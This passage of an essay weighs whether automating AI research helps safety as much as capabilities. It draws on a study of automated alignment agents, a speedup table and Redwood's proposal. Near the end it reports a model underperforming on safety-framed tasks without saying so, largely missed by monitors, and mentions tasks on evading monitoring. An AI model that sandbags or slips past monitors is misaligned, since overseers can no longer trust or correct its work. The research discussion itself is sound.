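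So the critic and the defender may both be right about the projects they have in mind. Opportunity cost is the larger consideration for a set of philosophy questions, which will almost certainly not transform AI research. But a new way of training models to reason without checkable answers is meant to be a breakthrough, and researchers can't dismiss the chance that it spreads. The calculation also treats every lost day as equally valuable, so it understates the harm to work that depends on serial time.

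### What automated alignment researchers have achieved

AI can already do some alignment research without special training in philosophy. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had the automated alignment researchers mentioned earlier work on ten faults, including flattery and leaking private information. Four AI agents first surveyed the literature on a fault. Five others then worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, testing them on a small model and sharing results. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one powerful chip.

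Each fault had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the remaining room for improvement a method had used:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

They combined the shares with a geometric mean, which penalizes a method for doing poorly on any one benchmark and gives a total of zero if any share is zero. For example, shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an arithmetic mean of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4.

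For each of the ten faults, the agents found methods that reduced it, and the top method also did better than the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced bad behaviour in almost all of the open-ended conversations designed to provoke it.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop a method. The ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. At about $4 an hour each, five agents would cost $128 for that time, excluding the cost of chips. One person working eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour would cost $1,200.

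The contest favored the agents, because the people could not see how their ideas performed and improve them, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine. More surprisingly, when they started 30 runs from a human idea and 30 without one, the human ideas made no clear difference to how well the agents did.

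These results strengthen the case for using AI in alignment research, but they support Redwood's proposal less. Benchmarks could measure every fault, so the agents needed little of the conceptual skill that Redwood wants to improve. The agents already do well on the part of alignment research most like ordinary machine-learning research, but the study doesn't show whether they could do the rest.

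The experiment also controlled only for losses of capability. An automatic check disqualified any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but not methods that raised them. That makes sense for a developer who wants a safe and useful model, but Hendrycks would want to know about gains as well as losses. A company could also replace the safety benchmarks with programming tests and use much the same system to improve capabilities.

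### Does AI help safety as much as it helps capabilities?

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, give a reason to expect that automating AI research will help safety less than capabilities. Automated researchers improve fastest where they can measure success, and safety is harder to measure than capability, partly because a model may hide its misbehaviour. Laws and institutions also adapt at a human pace.

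There are reasons to expect the opposite. Greenblatt and Stastny think that making AI safe to rely on benefits more from extra thinking, and less from extra chips, than capabilities research does. If so, plentiful AI labour and a limited supply of chips would favour safety. A participant in an earlier forum discussion argued that AI learns to do short tasks before long ones, and that many kinds of alignment research consist of tasks that take minutes or hours.

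What matters is how the two speeds compare. Suppose that without AI help, dangerous AI is seven years away, and that AI makes research ten times as fast except for a share that still moves at a human pace. If that share is s, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/10).

The table uses invented shares. It measures safety work by how many years it would have taken at the old speed.

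| | Human-paced share of safety research | Human-paced share of capabilities research | Years until dangerous AI | Years' worth of safety work done by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 100% | 100% | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| AI helps capabilities more | 50% | 20% | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Better conceptual skills, with little spillover | 30% | 18% | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| Better conceptual skills, with large spillover | 30% | 10% | 1.3 | 3.6 |

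In the second row, AI makes safety researchers nearly twice as productive, but the world is still only half as prepared. If better conceptual skills help capabilities only a little, safety researchers complete almost 40% more work despite having less time. If they help capabilities more, that gain disappears. People working on laws lose time in both cases, about seven weeks in the third row and more than seven months in the fourth.

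Nobody knows which row is closest to reality. Chan and colleagues note that there is little data on whether AI raises the productivity of safety teams and other teams by the same amount. They recommend that companies test AI on both kinds of research and survey their staff. A randomized trial, in which some researchers work with AI and others without it, would be more reliable but take much more effort.

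The best evidence of overall acceleration is still METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where one would expect automated research to do best. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Even research into how fast AI is accelerating can therefore have a capability externality, and redacting the evidence makes it harder for outsiders to judge the danger.

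The speed of safety research also depends on whether the AI does its best. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of graded items when a task was framed as safety research, but about 16% when a matching task was framed as capabilities research. At those rates, a safety team would have to assign 1.6 times as much work to get the same amount done. The model did worse work without openly refusing or saying so, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this.

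The result supports the critic's view that trust can be a tighter limit than skill, because making such a model cleverer would not make it try harder. But an earlier OpenAI model had essentially no gap, so the result doesn't show that AI is bound to favour capabilities. The drop was associated with the newer model's ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitoring. OpenAI thought that openly refusing many of those tasks would arguably have been right. Still, a company that planned to rely on AI for its alignment research would have got less research than it expected.

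Automation probably reduces the side effects of most alignment research. A company with thousands of automated researchers would soon discover on its own most of the techniques that a safety team might accidentally give it, so the team's work speeds up their discovery by less. The important exception is research that improves the automated researchers. Those improvements help produce the next model, which then does more research, and any time lost comes when safety researchers need it most.

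That makes Redwood's proposal riskier than ordinary alignment work, but the risk varies greatly with how researchers carry it out. A test of how well models judge philosophical arguments is probably worth having, since developers need to know whether a model can take over any conceptual research. Creating training data is a reasonable next step if experiments show that training on it does little to make models better at machine-learning research or at finding ways around supervision. The critic has the better argument about general techniques for improving reasoning where nobody can check the answer, because companies also want those techniques and would use them at once.
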